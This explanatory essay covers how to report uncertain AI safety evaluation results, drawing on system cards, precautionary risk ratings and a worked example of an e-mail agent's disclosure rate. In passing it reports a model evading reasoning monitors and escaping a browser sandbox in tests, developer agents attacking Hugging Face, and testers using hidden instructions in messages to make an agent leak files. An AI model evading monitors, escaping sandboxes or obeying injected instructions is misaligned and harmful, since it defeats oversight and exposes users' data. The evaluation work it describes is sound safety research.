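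Mastrandrea and colleagues cite evidence that readers interpret "likely" differently depending on how bad the outcome would be. A 10% chance of dying also sounds worse than a 90% chance of surviving, so they suggest giving both figures.

Many writers leave out uncertainty because they expect readers to trust them less if they include it. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, using five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, with 5,780 participants in total. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was stated in words rather than as a numerical range.

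Labels for the quality of evidence may have a larger effect. In *The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception of public health information about COVID-19* (2021), Schneider, Freeman and colleagues showed Americans a graphic about eye protection against Covid-19. People trusted the information less if the graphic described the evidence as low quality. Trust did not differ detectably between those who saw no label and those who saw "high quality". This second result seems to me more troubling than the loss of trust, because it suggests that readers trust unlabelled evidence as if it were high quality.

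### Stock phrases in AI reports

Reports on AI systems rely on a few phrases that sound like statements of probability but usually aren't. The fuller versions in this table use invented figures.

| Phrase | What it commits its author to | A fuller version |
|---|---|---|
| "We cannot rule out X." | The evidence does not exclude X. | "We put the chance of X at 10–30%. The evidence is weak, because the model now passes the only test that could have excluded X." |
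| "We found no evidence of X." | The author knows of no sign of X. | "Two testers searched for 40 hours and found no X. They found 7 of 10 planted cases." |
| "The risk is very low but not negligible." | The risk is above zero and below whatever the author would call low. | "We put the chance of X in the next year at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. The evidence is of moderate quality." |

"Cannot rule out" is true of both a 40% chance and a one-in-a-million chance, so the phrase doesn't indicate how likely the danger is. Being unable to rule out a danger may still be reason enough for a precaution.

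Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 shows how a developer can lose the ability to rule out a capability. Anthropic used to give its models a set of research tasks as "rule-out" tests. If a model failed them, it probably lacked the skills needed to speed up AI research significantly. Opus 5 exceeded the thresholds on all but two of the tasks, so Anthropic stopped counting the set as evidence that the model lacks those skills.

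Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 does not cross its threshold for automating AI research, as it had for earlier models. It now relies mainly on its staff's experience of working with the model, and also on a capability index and internal measures of research speed, which it publishes only in part. Outsiders can check much less of the evidence than they could for earlier models. A separate line on the quality of the evidence would make that change visible.

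The strength of a "no evidence of" claim depends on the search behind it. In the summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic reports "no indication" that the model can develop novel offensive cyber capabilities and says it has "not found evidence" of a critical-severity jailbreak. Neither sentence includes how much Anthropic searched or how likely it was to find a problem if one existed, so a reader has to look for both elsewhere in the card.

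Medical reviewers face the same problem. In nine studies of compression stockings on long flights, none of the 2,821 participants developed a blood clot in the lung. Schünemann and colleagues allow a rating of "high" certainty for such a result if the researchers assessed the outcome properly. Even then, the 95% upper bound on the risk of a clot is about 1 in 940.

Calling a risk "very low but not negligible" also leaves unclear how likely the harm is and how severe it would be, because risk combines the two. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a file is a smaller risk than the same chance of losing a city. A climate scientist might also take "very low" as a comment on the evidence, because climate reports use it as a level of confidence.

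### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic has used such labels for the risk from misaligned models since its *2025 pilot risk report* (2025). It repeated the label almost word for word for Claude Opus 4.6 and kept "very low" in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5. The label changed in the summer of 2026, in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, three weeks before the card for Opus 5.5.

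| Model | Date of system card | Anthropic's wording |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | Pilot report, 2025 | "very low, but not completely negligible" |
| Opus 4.6 | Sabotage report, 2026 | "Very low but not negligible" |
| Sonnet 5 | 30 June 2026 | Very low, "though higher than for previous Sonnet models" |
| Opus 5 | 24 July 2026 | Very low, but higher than for models before Claude Mythos Preview |
| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | "low rather than very low" |
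| Opus 5.5 | 22 September 2026 | Still low |

None of these statements comes with a percentage. Anthropic thought the risk had risen with Mythos Preview but kept the label, then changed it a few months later. Without a scale, readers can't tell which increase was larger, or how close the risk already was to the border between labels. The same card for Opus 5 reports a general capability index of 162.1, with a 95% interval from 158.0 to 167.3.

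The description of the harm also varies. The detailed assessment for Opus 5 covers "significantly harmful outcomes" that misaligned actions substantially enable, while the summaries for the September models cover catastrophic harm. If these are different events, "very low" and "low" can't be compared directly. If the wording is meant literally, the change would be larger than it looks, because catastrophes should be rarer than significant harms.

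Anthropic attributes the change to its "increased uncertainty" after it disclosed incidents involving its models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations. That could mean the harm has become more probable, the evidence has become weaker, or both. Greater uncertainty can raise the overall probability of harm without changing the best guess. Suppose a developer is 99% sure that the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 10,000, but thinks there is a 1% chance that it is 1 in 100. The overall chance is about 0.02%. If an incident raises that 1% to 10%, the best guess is still 1 in 10,000, but the overall chance rises to about 0.11%, more than five times as high.

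These numbers are invented, and Anthropic may have reasoned differently, but a reader's response would depend on which meaning was intended. If the harm has become more probable, the natural response is to add safeguards. If the main problem is weaker evidence, better tests might restore the earlier assessment.

The headings in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) are more specific than the labels in the cards, but they contain no numbers. One claim is that unknown severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely", and its supporting claims use "unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely". "Somewhat unlikely" is on neither of the scales above, and an intelligence analyst would take "unlikely" to mean a 20–45% chance, which is presumably not what Anthropic meant. A numerical range in brackets after each term would make the intended probability clear.

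### The case for a plain verdict

A report should put the answer first. A chief operating officer who asks a yes-or-no question may have ten minutes to read the reply. Many reports give her a page of ratings and percentages and leave her to work out the answer, which is the evaluators' job. ODNI requires a clear main message at the start, and the probiotics review fitted its message into a few words with the rating beside it. The e-mail firm's evaluators can write "Keep approval for now" and put the probability and the quality of the evidence underneath.

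Writers should also not hedge findings that aren't in doubt, because readers can't tell which doubts matter if every sentence has a qualifier. Mastrandrea and colleagues let authors state a finding as fact when the evidence is overwhelming. For example, a report should say that the scorer missed 24 of 60 planted disclosures, not that it "may have had some limitations".

The worry that people will exploit stated doubt is harder to answer, because the participants in the trust experiments had no stake in the figures they read. A sales director whose product is late may quote "the evidence is very weak" as a reason to ignore the evaluators. A competitor may quote the same words to argue that nobody should ever release such a product. The experiments don't show how readers with a stake in the findings respond to a report that states its doubts.

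Still, vague doubt is easier to exploit than specific doubt. Anyone can use "More research is needed" to support their position, but the sales director can do much less with "The evidence is weak because nobody has checked real drafts, and checking 240 of them would take a week." The firm also wrote down in advance the claim it would need before dropping approval, so weak evidence for that claim counts against release, whoever quotes it. Leaving the doubt out protects the evaluators only until an employee finds the first misdirected contract and people ask what the evaluators knew.

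### The firm's confidence line

The firm's 5% applies only if "unsafe" means a disclosure rate of 1 in 200. For a rate of 1 in 2,000, the firm can use the earlier figure of 43%, which assumed perfect checks, because the hand search covered the attachments where the scorer had missed disclosures.

The firm can also state how far the next piece of evidence could move its estimate, which gives "very low" a concrete meaning. If it read 240 randomly chosen real drafts and found no disclosure, the 5% would fall to about 1.5%, whereas a single disclosure would raise it to the 61% calculated earlier. The line for the record is:

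Starting from even odds in each comparison, we put the chance at about 5% that the agent makes a wrongful disclosure in 1 task in 200 rather than 1 in 20,000. That chance rises to 11% if variants of a template have a correlation of 0.1. The chance that the rate is 1 in 2,000 rather than 1 in 20,000 is about 43%.

Our confidence in the evidence is moderate for simulated tasks like ours but very low for real work, because nobody has checked any real drafts. Reading 240 of them could lower the 5% figure to below 2% or raise it above 60%.

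## Recommending an action when the evidence does not settle the question

The e-mail firm's chief operating officer still has to decide what to do with that line. Her evaluators haven't shown whether the agent stays within the limit of 1 disclosure in 20,000 tasks. Keeping approval for another quarter is also a choice, and it costs money.

### Five options

- Proceed. This makes sense when the possible harm is mild, someone would notice it quickly and the release is easy to undo. It also makes sense when delay does serious harm of its own.
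- Proceed with limits. Fewer users, fewer permissions or a human check may remove most of the harm and keep most of the benefit. The developer has to know which limits would stop the harm, and must be able to enforce them, which it can't do once people have downloaded the model's weights.
- Treat the threshold as crossed. The developer applies the safeguards it prepared for a proven danger, while saying openly that it hasn't proved the danger. This suits severe harms, as long as the safeguards already exist.
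- Buy more evidence. This is worthwhile if a feasible test could change the decision and the result would arrive in time.
- Defer. Holding a system back suits severe, irreversible harms that no available safeguard would prevent. Without a date or a test that could end it, a deferral is really a refusal.

Decision-makers can combine these, for instance by releasing with limits while they gather more evidence.

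### What the options cost

The search of the attachments brought the chance of an unsafe agent down to 5%. If the chief operating officer had to decide on the scorer's clean run alone, that chance would be 14%, based on even starting odds and the run's likelihood ratio of 0.17. As before, releasing an unsafe agent counts as a loss of 10, and needlessly keeping approval for a quarter counts as a loss of 1.

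She could also choose a limited release, in which the agent writes to colleagues on its own and an employee still approves messages to outsiders. Suppose that this costs 0.2, because about a fifth of the messages go outside, and that it averts 95% of the loss from an unsafe agent. The expected costs are:

- Release: 0.144 × 10 = 1.44
- Delay (keep approval for every message): 0.856 × 1 = 0.86
- Release with limits: 0.2 + 0.05 × 1.44 = 0.27

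The limited release is clearly the cheapest, but that depends on the inputs. Each later row of this table varies the first, except the third, which builds on the second.

| Change | Release | Delay | Release with limits | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (14% chance of "unsafe") | 1.44 | 0.86 | 0.27 | Limits |
| Employees also search the attachments (5%) | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.22 | Limits |
| They then find one disclosure in 240 real drafts (61%) | 6.10 | 0.39 | 0.50 | Delay |
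| An unsafe release costs 100 | 14.4 | 0.86 | 0.92 | Delay |
| The limits avert only half of the loss | 1.44 | 0.86 | 0.92 | Delay |
| The firm would notice and withdraw an unsafe agent within a week | 0.11 | 0.86 | 0.21 | Release |

With the original costs, the limited release is cheapest whenever the chance of "unsafe" is between about 2% and 53%. Both 5% and 11% fall in that range, so the project team and the statistician don't need to settle which estimate is better to make this decision.

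The fourth row shows that limits may not be enough when the possible harm is very severe, because the 5% of the loss they fail to avert is then large enough to outweigh the benefit of not delaying. People who can't agree on how bad an unsafe release would be can instead calculate how bad it would have to be to justify delay. If there is a 14% chance that the system is unsafe, delay is better than the limited release only if an unsafe release is more than about 91 times as bad as needless delay. They may still agree on whether it is that bad.

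The last row assumes that the damage builds up evenly over the quarter, so one week causes a thirteenth of it. If the harm is a pandemic, withdrawing the system after a week will not help much. The row also assumes that somebody finds out about the damage, but a stranger who receives the wrong contract may never report it.

### Whether more evidence is worth its price

A test is worth running only if some possible result would change what the decision-maker does. The value of the information is how much it lowers the expected loss from the decision, before subtracting the cost of the test.

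Suppose the firm still puts the probability at 14% and could read 240 real drafts. If it could only release or delay, reading them would lower the expected cost from 0.86 to 0.44, because the firm would release after a clean result instead of delaying. If it could also choose the limited release, reading them would lower the expected cost only from 0.27 to 0.21, because the firm would choose the limited release with or without a clean result and would delay only if it found a disclosure.

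Reading the drafts takes a week. Keeping full approval for that week would lose about 0.07, slightly more than the 0.06 the reading is worth. The firm should therefore start the limited release and read the drafts at the same time. Developers without a good interim option have a much stronger reason to wait for results.

### Precautionary ratings and what followed

AI developers have faced the same choice with much larger stakes. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections against theft of the model and its misuse for weapons. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* states that the company had not determined whether the model needed them. Its policy required the stricter level for any model that it had not found to be sufficiently far below the threshold, so uncertainty favoured protection. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter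 Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic said that the company wasn't certain the model posed severe bioweapon risks but hadn't ruled them out.

One trial measured how much the model helped people with acquiring bioweapons. *Primers • Claude 4*, a secondary summary of Anthropic's system card, reports that the group with the model scored 63% and the control group 25%. That ratio of 2.53 is just under Anthropic's limit of 2.8. But each score had a margin of 13 percentage points. Moving the scores that far in opposite directions gives ratios from 1.3 to 6.3, so the trial couldn't show whether the model was above or below the limit.

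Anthropic kept the protections narrow. Its filters blocked extended help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and it capped the rate at which data could leave its systems, so that a thief would struggle to copy the large model files unnoticed. It also wanted to practise using the protections before it needed them, and said it might remove or adjust them if it found the model was below the threshold. Ho and Berg judged this precaution largely justified.

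Two months later, OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent, a model that browses the web and carries out tasks, as "High" for biology. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from deploying a High model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. In its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which is the definition of High. But earlier models had been close to that threshold, and OpenAI argued that several small improvements can together carry a model across it, even if none looks important alone.

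The test results were mixed. The agent did no better than earlier models on virology troubleshooting, though all of them beat the average human score. It scored higher than the other models on errors planted in laboratory protocols, but lower than the median expert. The outside evaluator SecureBio gave it ten very hard biology questions that depended on searching the literature. It answered four, while OpenAI's o3 averaged 1.5. Experts found mistakes in its advice that could set a semi-experienced person back by months. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for choosing the High rating without definitive evidence.

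Later evidence hasn't settled either case. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, novices used models from the same summer with their safety classifiers switched off, so the classifiers can't explain why the models helped so little. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for one of the tasks. But the trial couldn't rule out a substantial benefit. The absence of a known attack also doesn't show that the safeguards were unnecessary, because they were meant to prevent one.

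On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after a few days of preliminary tests, it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra was Critical. A Critical model can, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and began to monitor all of the model's work as an agent. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for a Critical model during development as well as before release, so the company could not wait until launch to act.

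The confirmation came 25 days later. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on a benchmark of known vulnerabilities. Because the model might have seen those vulnerabilities in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent ones. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer running it. OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold and released it two days later, limiting its most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

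The rating was settled, but the strength of the safeguards was less certain. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, so other layers have to stop most of the rest. One layer monitors the model's written reasoning. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling that reasoning and could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to.

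OpenAI could find out within a month whether the model could attack software because it could let the model try in a controlled setting. Nobody can test bioweapons that way, so the uncertainty behind a precautionary rating for biology may last for years.

### The case against acting on unproven risk

Precautions can be expensive and can disrupt legitimate work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) mentions "great cost and delays" to its research and estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. Some of this was a response to the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, so the rating did not cause all of it. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the safeguards may also interrupt users' legitimate tasks that have nothing to do with cybersecurity,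 and interrupted tasks that run through OpenAI's programming interface will simply stop. If the safeguards interrupt a defender's search for security flaws, those flaws stay open for longer.

People who call for precaution rarely say how much they would give up for it. A developer that chooses delay over release when there is a 1% chance that the system is unsafe is treating an unsafe release as at least 99 times as bad as a needless delay. That ratio may be right for a weapon that could kill millions, but someone should have to defend it. Otherwise the same reasoning could justify delaying almost any system, since no test can rule out every danger.

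False alarms also wear people out. If the e-mail agent is exactly at the firm's limit, employees will check about 19,999 harmless tasks for every one with a wrongful disclosure, and they probably won't read the last message as carefully as the first. Less careful checking weakens both the limited release and full approval, so delay is less safe than the firm's calculation assumes. Similarly, if a developer says "we cannot rule it out" about every new model, readers may stop paying attention before the warning that matters most.

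Thresholds lose their meaning when developers act as if a model had crossed them without finding out whether it has. One commenter on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, couldn't tell how Anthropic distinguished a model that had reached ASL-3 from one that it treated as if it had. Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but Anthropic (2026) admitted in February that the thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous" than expected and that its own uncertainty made a weak case to outsiders. Governments have little reason to burden a whole industry because one company can't interpret its own tests.

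### The case against waiting for proof

Proof of danger often arrives too late to be useful. Anthropic says its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can't argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. Laboratory studies could provide better evidence, but stronger models are already available by the time they finish, so a developer that waited for each study would always be making decisions about the previous model.

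Some harms can't be conclusively proven until they happen. A company can quickly remove a needless filter, but it can't recall a pathogen or published model weights. Requiring proof of danger before restricting a system also favours release more heavily than most people would accept if they saw the numbers. A developer that restricts a system only when it is 95% sure of the danger is treating a needless restriction as 19 times as bad as an unsafe release.

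OpenAI's argument about small improvements makes waiting look even worse. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, no single test result will seem like enough reason to act.

Safeguards also take time to build, so a developer that waits for proof before starting may have none working when the proof comes. Anthropic found that its rating led it to develop better filters, and that it could apply ASL-3 on its own at a reasonable cost. It is less confident about higher levels, some of which may be impossible without help from governments. With Astra, 25 days passed between the first warning and the confirmation. If OpenAI had waited for confirmation, it would have run a Critical model internally during that time without the stricter controls.

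For severe harms that can't be undone, the case against waiting is stronger. The objections about cost and fatigue are good reasons to keep precautions narrow, but they don't justify doing nothing. The objection about thresholds is harder to answer, because people gradually come to treat a precautionary rating with no end date as an established fact. Developers can reduce that problem by publishing two statements, such as "treated as High" and "not shown to be High", and by saying what evidence would allow them to end the precaution.

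Objections about cost matter more when the harms are milder, as with most misdirected e-mails. In those cases, a limited release can produce the missing evidence.

### What a staged release can show

In a staged release, a developer begins with few users or few tasks and expands only if the results are good enough. This is sometimes the only way to get the evidence. For example, a maker of self-driving cars would need about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its cars are as safe as the average American driver. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) uses this example and proposes the more modest question of how much further a system with a clean record can operate before the chance of an accident becomes unacceptable.

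The method needs the probability, judged before use begins, that the system has no dangerous fault. It then makes the most pessimistic assumption about how often a faulty system would fail. For example, a regulator might want a 95% chance of no accident in the next stage.

| Prior probability of no dangerous fault | Further use that a clean record supports |
|---|---|
| 92% | Five times as much as so far |
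| 82% | As much again |
| 50% | A fifth as much |

A clean record therefore only slightly raises the confidence of someone who began with serious doubts, and that person should expand in small steps.

The method is based on the amount of use rather than time. With a prior probability of 92%, one clean year supports five more years of operation if the fleet stays the same size. If new cars join at a steady rate from the beginning, it supports only about a year and a half, because the growing fleet reaches five times the first year's use sooner. Bishop and colleagues simulate a two-year pilot with five vehicles, after which ten new vehicles arrive every month. The period for which the operator can be confident falls to 10 months. If only three vehicles a month arrive in the first year of production, the period never falls below 15.4 months.

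Software use can expand much faster than a fleet. If a firm runs its agent on 100 tasks a day for 50 days, a five-fold allowance on those 5,000 tasks permits 25,000 more. At the e-mail firm's full volume, the agent would use up that allowance in about eight working days.

The record is useful only if neither the system nor its use changes. Results from summer are weak evidence about driving on ice, and an update can invalidate the earlier record unless the developer can show that it made the system no less safe. This version of the method also stops working after a single accident, because one accident proves that the system has faults. The e-mail firm can't use it because nobody believes that the agent will never make a mistake, so the firm has to count disclosures instead.

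### Stages for the e-mail agent

Suppose the firm begins its limited release with 20,000 real tasks, a tenth of what it handles in a quarter. An employee approves each message to an outsider before it is sent, and other employees read internal messages after they are sent, so that the firm can count every disclosure. This reading costs extra, but it can stop once the firm has its answer.

The employees find one disclosure, so the observed rate is exactly the rate the firm would accept, but the one-sided 95% upper bound on the true rate is about 1 in 4,200 tasks, or 47 disclosures a quarter. This bound assumes the tasks are independent and the employees miss no disclosures. If they miss one in ten, the bound rises to about 1 in 3,800.

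Before this stage, the firm put the chance that the agent's disclosure rate was 1 in 2,000 rather than 1 in 20,000 at about 43%. An agent with the higher rate would make about ten disclosures in 20,000 tasks, and would make exactly one, as this agent did, only 0.05% of the time. The result lowers the chance of the higher rate to about 0.1%. But it barely distinguishes an agent at the limit from one at twice the limit, so the firm can't drop the remaining approvals yet.

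If the firm checks another 80,000 tasks and finds no further disclosure, the bound will fall to about 1 in 21,000, just inside the limit. For this bound to be valid, the firm must have set the total of 100,000 tasks and the allowance of one disclosure in advance, as with the earlier test. Even an agent whose disclosure rate is one-fifth of the limit has a 45% chance of completing the extra 80,000 tasks without a disclosure, so the restrictions on the agent may stay in place longer than its true rate warrants.

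### Expiry dates and review triggers

A decision made on unsettled evidence should have an end date and a list of events that would end it sooner. Anthropic said in 2025 that it might lift Opus 4's protections after further tests, but its announcement set no deadline for deciding. Its 2026 policy schedules Risk Reports every three to six months. The policy has also changed quickly, with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) taking effect less than five months after version 3.0.

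Any change that takes the system outside the scope statement should trigger a review, and so should a new version of the test. On 22 September 2026, less than three weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI (2026) noted in the system card that it had updated some of its alignment evaluations and added Astra's results on the new versions.

The number of failures that triggers a stop should depend on the number of tasks. One disclosure was a good reason to stop in the test of 600 simulated tasks, but an agent at the limit has about a 63% chance of making at least one in 20,000 tasks. If the firm stops at the fourth disclosure instead, it will stop such an agent only 2% of the time, but it will stop an agent with a rate of 1 in 2,000 about 99% of the time. An agent with a rate of 1 in 200 would typically reach its fourth disclosure after about 800 tasks. The firm would stop an agent at twice the limit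 only 14% of the time, so this trigger can't replace the upper bound.

The firm should also decide what happens if the review is late or inconclusive. For its most urgent monitoring alerts, OpenAI expects its teams to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. Without a rule like this, a busy organisation will tend to continue what it is already doing.

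The firm's record after the first stage could read:

"We recommend continuing the limited release, in which an employee approves the agent's messages to outsiders and other employees read its messages to colleagues after they are sent. This is a precaution, because we have not shown whether the agent stays within our limit of 1 disclosure in 20,000 tasks. We found one disclosure in 20,000 real tasks, which gives an upper bound on the disclosure rate of about 1 in 4,200."

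"We will decide again after 80,000 more tasks or on 31 March 2027, whichever comes first. We will stop and review sooner if the agent, its tools or its permissions change, or if it makes a fourth disclosure in any block of 20,000 tasks. If nobody has completed the review by 31 March, every message will need approval again."

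## Writing the statement, and checking one written by others

The firm's record after its first stage makes sense only to people who already know what the agent did in 600 simulated tasks, what the scorer missed and which kinds of work nobody has tried. An auditor, a client or a new manager needs a statement that puts all of this in one place. The firm should have written it in November 2026, after the test and the search of attachments but before it let the agent send anything on its own.

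### Eight parts in order

1. Claim: what has to be true for the decision to be right, and whether the evidence supports it.
2. Finding: what the testers observed, with the number of failures, the number of trials and the unit they counted.
3. Bound: the highest failure rate still compatible with the finding, beside the rate the decision-maker would accept.
4. Scope: the system version, users, conditions and period.
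5. Confidence: how probable the bad outcome is and, separately, how good the evidence is.
6. Not shown: the uses and dangers that the test did not cover.
7. Action: what the writers recommend, and who decides.
8. Review: the date or event that ends the decision.

The claim comes before the finding because "none in 600" means little until readers know what rate the firm needs. The gaps come just before the action because whoever takes the action accepts them. The headline gives the recommended action first:

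"We recommend letting the agent write to colleagues without approval, but continuing to approve its messages to outsiders. We found no wrongful disclosure in 600 simulated tasks, but the true rate could still be 100 times our limit, and nobody has checked the agent's real work."

The full statement takes the eight parts in order:

"The chief operating officer asked whether version 3.2 of the e-mail agent will make a wrongful disclosure in at most 1 in 20,000 tasks next quarter. Our evidence does not show that it will. We found no wrongful disclosure, sent or attempted, in 600 simulated tasks (60 templates with 10 variants each). Our scorer had missed 24 of 60 planted disclosures, all in attachments, so two employees also opened every attachment. The one-sided 95% upper bound on the disclosure rate is 0.5% of tasks if all tasks were independent, and 0.7% with an assumed correlation of 0.1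 between variants of a template. At 200,000 tasks a quarter, these bounds correspond to about 1,000 and 1,400 disclosures; our limit is 10. The finding applies to the agent as it was on 2 November 2026, with the outgoing-mail filter off, on tasks that our own testers wrote in English, with 50 contacts and no earlier messages. Starting from even odds, we put the chance at 5% to 11% that the agent's rate is 1 in 200 rather than 1 in 20,000, and at about 43% that it is 1 in 2,000 rather than 1 in 20,000. Our confidence in the evidence is moderate for simulated tasks and very low for real work. We have not shown how the agent handles real tasks, other languages, long threads or hostile messages, or whether it recognised that the mailbox was simulated. We recommend that the agent write to colleagues without approval, while an employee approves each message to an outsider and other employees read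 the internal messages after they are sent. The chief operating officer will decide, and will decide again after 20,000 real tasks or on 31 January 2027, whichever comes first, or sooner if the agent, its tools or its permissions change or it makes a fourth disclosure."

When the first stage ends with one disclosure in 20,000 real tasks, the firm has to rewrite most of this statement but should leave the claim unchanged. The new headline would be "Keep approving the agent's messages to outsiders. It made one wrongful disclosure in 20,000 real tasks, which is exactly the rate we accept, but the true rate could be nearly five times as high." The firm should keep the November version on file so that anyone can compare the two and see whether it has quietly lowered the standard.

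### The same test, badly reported

A hurried project team might write, "Testing found no disclosures; the agent is safe to deploy." Almost every part of that statement is faulty.

| Words | What is wrong | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| "Testing" | Readers can't tell 6 tasks from 600,000, or simulated tasks from real ones. | "600 simulated tasks, from 60 templates" |
| "found no disclosures" | Nobody can judge the search or see how high the rate might still be. | "The scorer missed 24 of 60 planted cases, so we opened every attachment. The upper bound is 0.5% to 0.7%." |
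| The semicolon | It takes the place of an argument that real tasks are like simulated ones and that the remaining risk is acceptable. | "Nobody has checked real work." |
| "the agent" | The sentence covers any version, with any tools. | "Version 3.2, as it was on 2 November 2026" |
| "is" | The statement never expires. | "We will decide again by 31 January 2027." |
| "safe" | It names no harm and no rate, so hardly any result could refute it. | "At most 1 wrongful disclosure in 20,000 tasks" |
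| "to deploy" | It leaves out the other options and who decides. | "We recommend a limited release. The chief operating officer will decide." |

The problem with the sentence is harder to notice because its first half is true. A colleague who checks it against the test log will find no disclosures and may approve it.

A report of a failure can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a security team hides instructions in 40 incoming messages, and the agent sends out a client's file three times. "The agent leaks client files 7.5% of the time" again leaves out the test conditions and the version, and it presents the team's success rate as a forecast. A better version is: "In 3 of 40 attempts, testers who hid instructions in an incoming message made version 3.2 send out a client's file. They wrote the messages to succeed, so the result does not show how often the agent would leak files in ordinary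 work. We recommend keeping the agent away from outside mail until someone has fixed the flaw."

### What four published templates ask for

A firm can use the STREAM standard by McCaslin and colleagues instead of inventing its own form. The standard lists 28 things that a report on a chemical or biological benchmark should contain, and it comes with a three-page template. Graders give one point, half a point or nothing for each item. Many of the items concern how the developer built and graded the test, which safeguards were active and how people scored on the same questions. The list also includes three things that reports often lack: an example question with a note on whether it is typical, a prediction of how models will do in the near future, and the time the developer allowed for interpreting the results before release. Graders count only what is in the report itself, so a report gets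 no credit for a human comparison score that appears only in the benchmark's original paper.

STREAM grades how well a test is reported and leaves readers to judge the test itself. A report on a badly flawed test could get full marks if it described the test well enough for outsiders to see the flaws. The standard is also insufficient for reports on attack campaigns and on trials that measure how much a model helps people, because those reports need additional details.

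Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) observe in *Evaluation Cards* that people rarely fill in forms, so their software collects published results and completes as much of a card as it can, with no compulsory fields. Each card flags gaps in the documentation and missing settings needed to repeat the test. It also shows who reported the score and whether scores from different sources are comparable. For example, the claim "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" refers to accuracy on the advanced part of a 500-problem version of that benchmark, as reported by one testing company.

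They applied the cards to more than 100,000 results for 5,816 models. At least one basic setting was missing for 96.5% of model and test combinations. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, so readers usually had nothing to compare it with. When several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the 5% threshold about half the time. Some of the missing settings may be in documents the software did not read, but a busy reader may not find them either.

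Palia and colleagues propose a record with 13 groups of fields, ending with a summary that links the evidence to the claim and the claim to the action. The firm's summary would read: "Results from 600 clean simulated tasks do not support the claim that version 3.2 of the agent makes at most 1 wrongful disclosure in 20,000 real tasks. They also do not establish how it handles real work or hostile messages. Dropping approval requires support for that claim, so we recommend a limited release, with a review after 20,000 tasks."

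The writer must choose one of five verdicts: the evidence supports the claim, partially supports it, does not support it, contradicts it, or leaves the matter indeterminate. Separate verdicts for "does not support" and "contradicts" help prevent a common confusion between the two. Even if the evidence doesn't support the claim that the firm's agent is within the limit, the agent may well be within it. But the summary has no place for counts, a bound or a probability, which stay in the longer record, so someone who reads only the summary can't tell whether the evidence fell just short or was a hundred times too weak.

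Kaur's template for null results requires the most arithmetic. Evaluators fill in its 22 fields once for each model and kind of harm. They enter the trial unit, the failures and trials, both versions of the upper bound, the likelihood ratio and the strongest claim that the design permits. If the harm may be too rare for any feasible test, they should say so and name the other evidence they rely on. The e-mail firm would have to leave some fields empty. For example, it has no reference agent known to disclose files, so it can't measure how often its whole procedure would detect such an agent.

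| Part of the statement | McCaslin and colleagues | Reuel and colleagues | Palia and colleagues | Kaur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Finding and bound | Scores and uncertainty | Scores, if published | Yes | Yes, in most detail |
| Scope | Version and safeguards, but no period | Settings, if published | Yes | Procedure, but no version or dates |
| Confidence | How much each test can show | Flags for gaps and conflicts | A verdict, but no probability | A likelihood ratio |
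| Not shown | Limits of each test | Missing fields | Yes | Distance from real use |
| Action and review | No | No | Yes | No |

A firm that wants a single form could use the record by Palia and colleagues and enter Kaur's numbers in the results field. For a biological test, the form would also need STREAM's questions about graders and human comparison scores.

### What a writer may withhold

Publishing some details of a test would help an attacker or expose clients or trade secrets. When Anthropic removed passages from its 2025 pilot report for reasons like these, it let METR and an internal review team read the removed text and asked both whether the removals were appropriate.

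McCaslin and colleagues recommend a similar approach for dangerous details. The developer leaves them out of the report, shows them to an independent body such as a government testing institute, and prints that body's statement in the report. A developer that does this loses no points. Their sample test question on altering a pathogen omits the pathogen, the trait and the steps of the answer, but it shows roughly how long the missing steps are and includes a note that the question is slightly harder than the median. The length and the note indicate how demanding the test was without revealing the answer.

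A writer should also make clear whether missing information is being withheld or doesn't exist, because readers can't tell which from a black bar or an empty field. Palia and colleagues use separate entries for "withheld" and "not assessed", and require a "withheld" entry to include a reason and explain how withholding the information affects scrutiny. In a footnote to its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic says it removed some content to protect intellectual property. This gives the reason, but readers can't tell what kind of evidence is missing or whether the conclusion depends on it.

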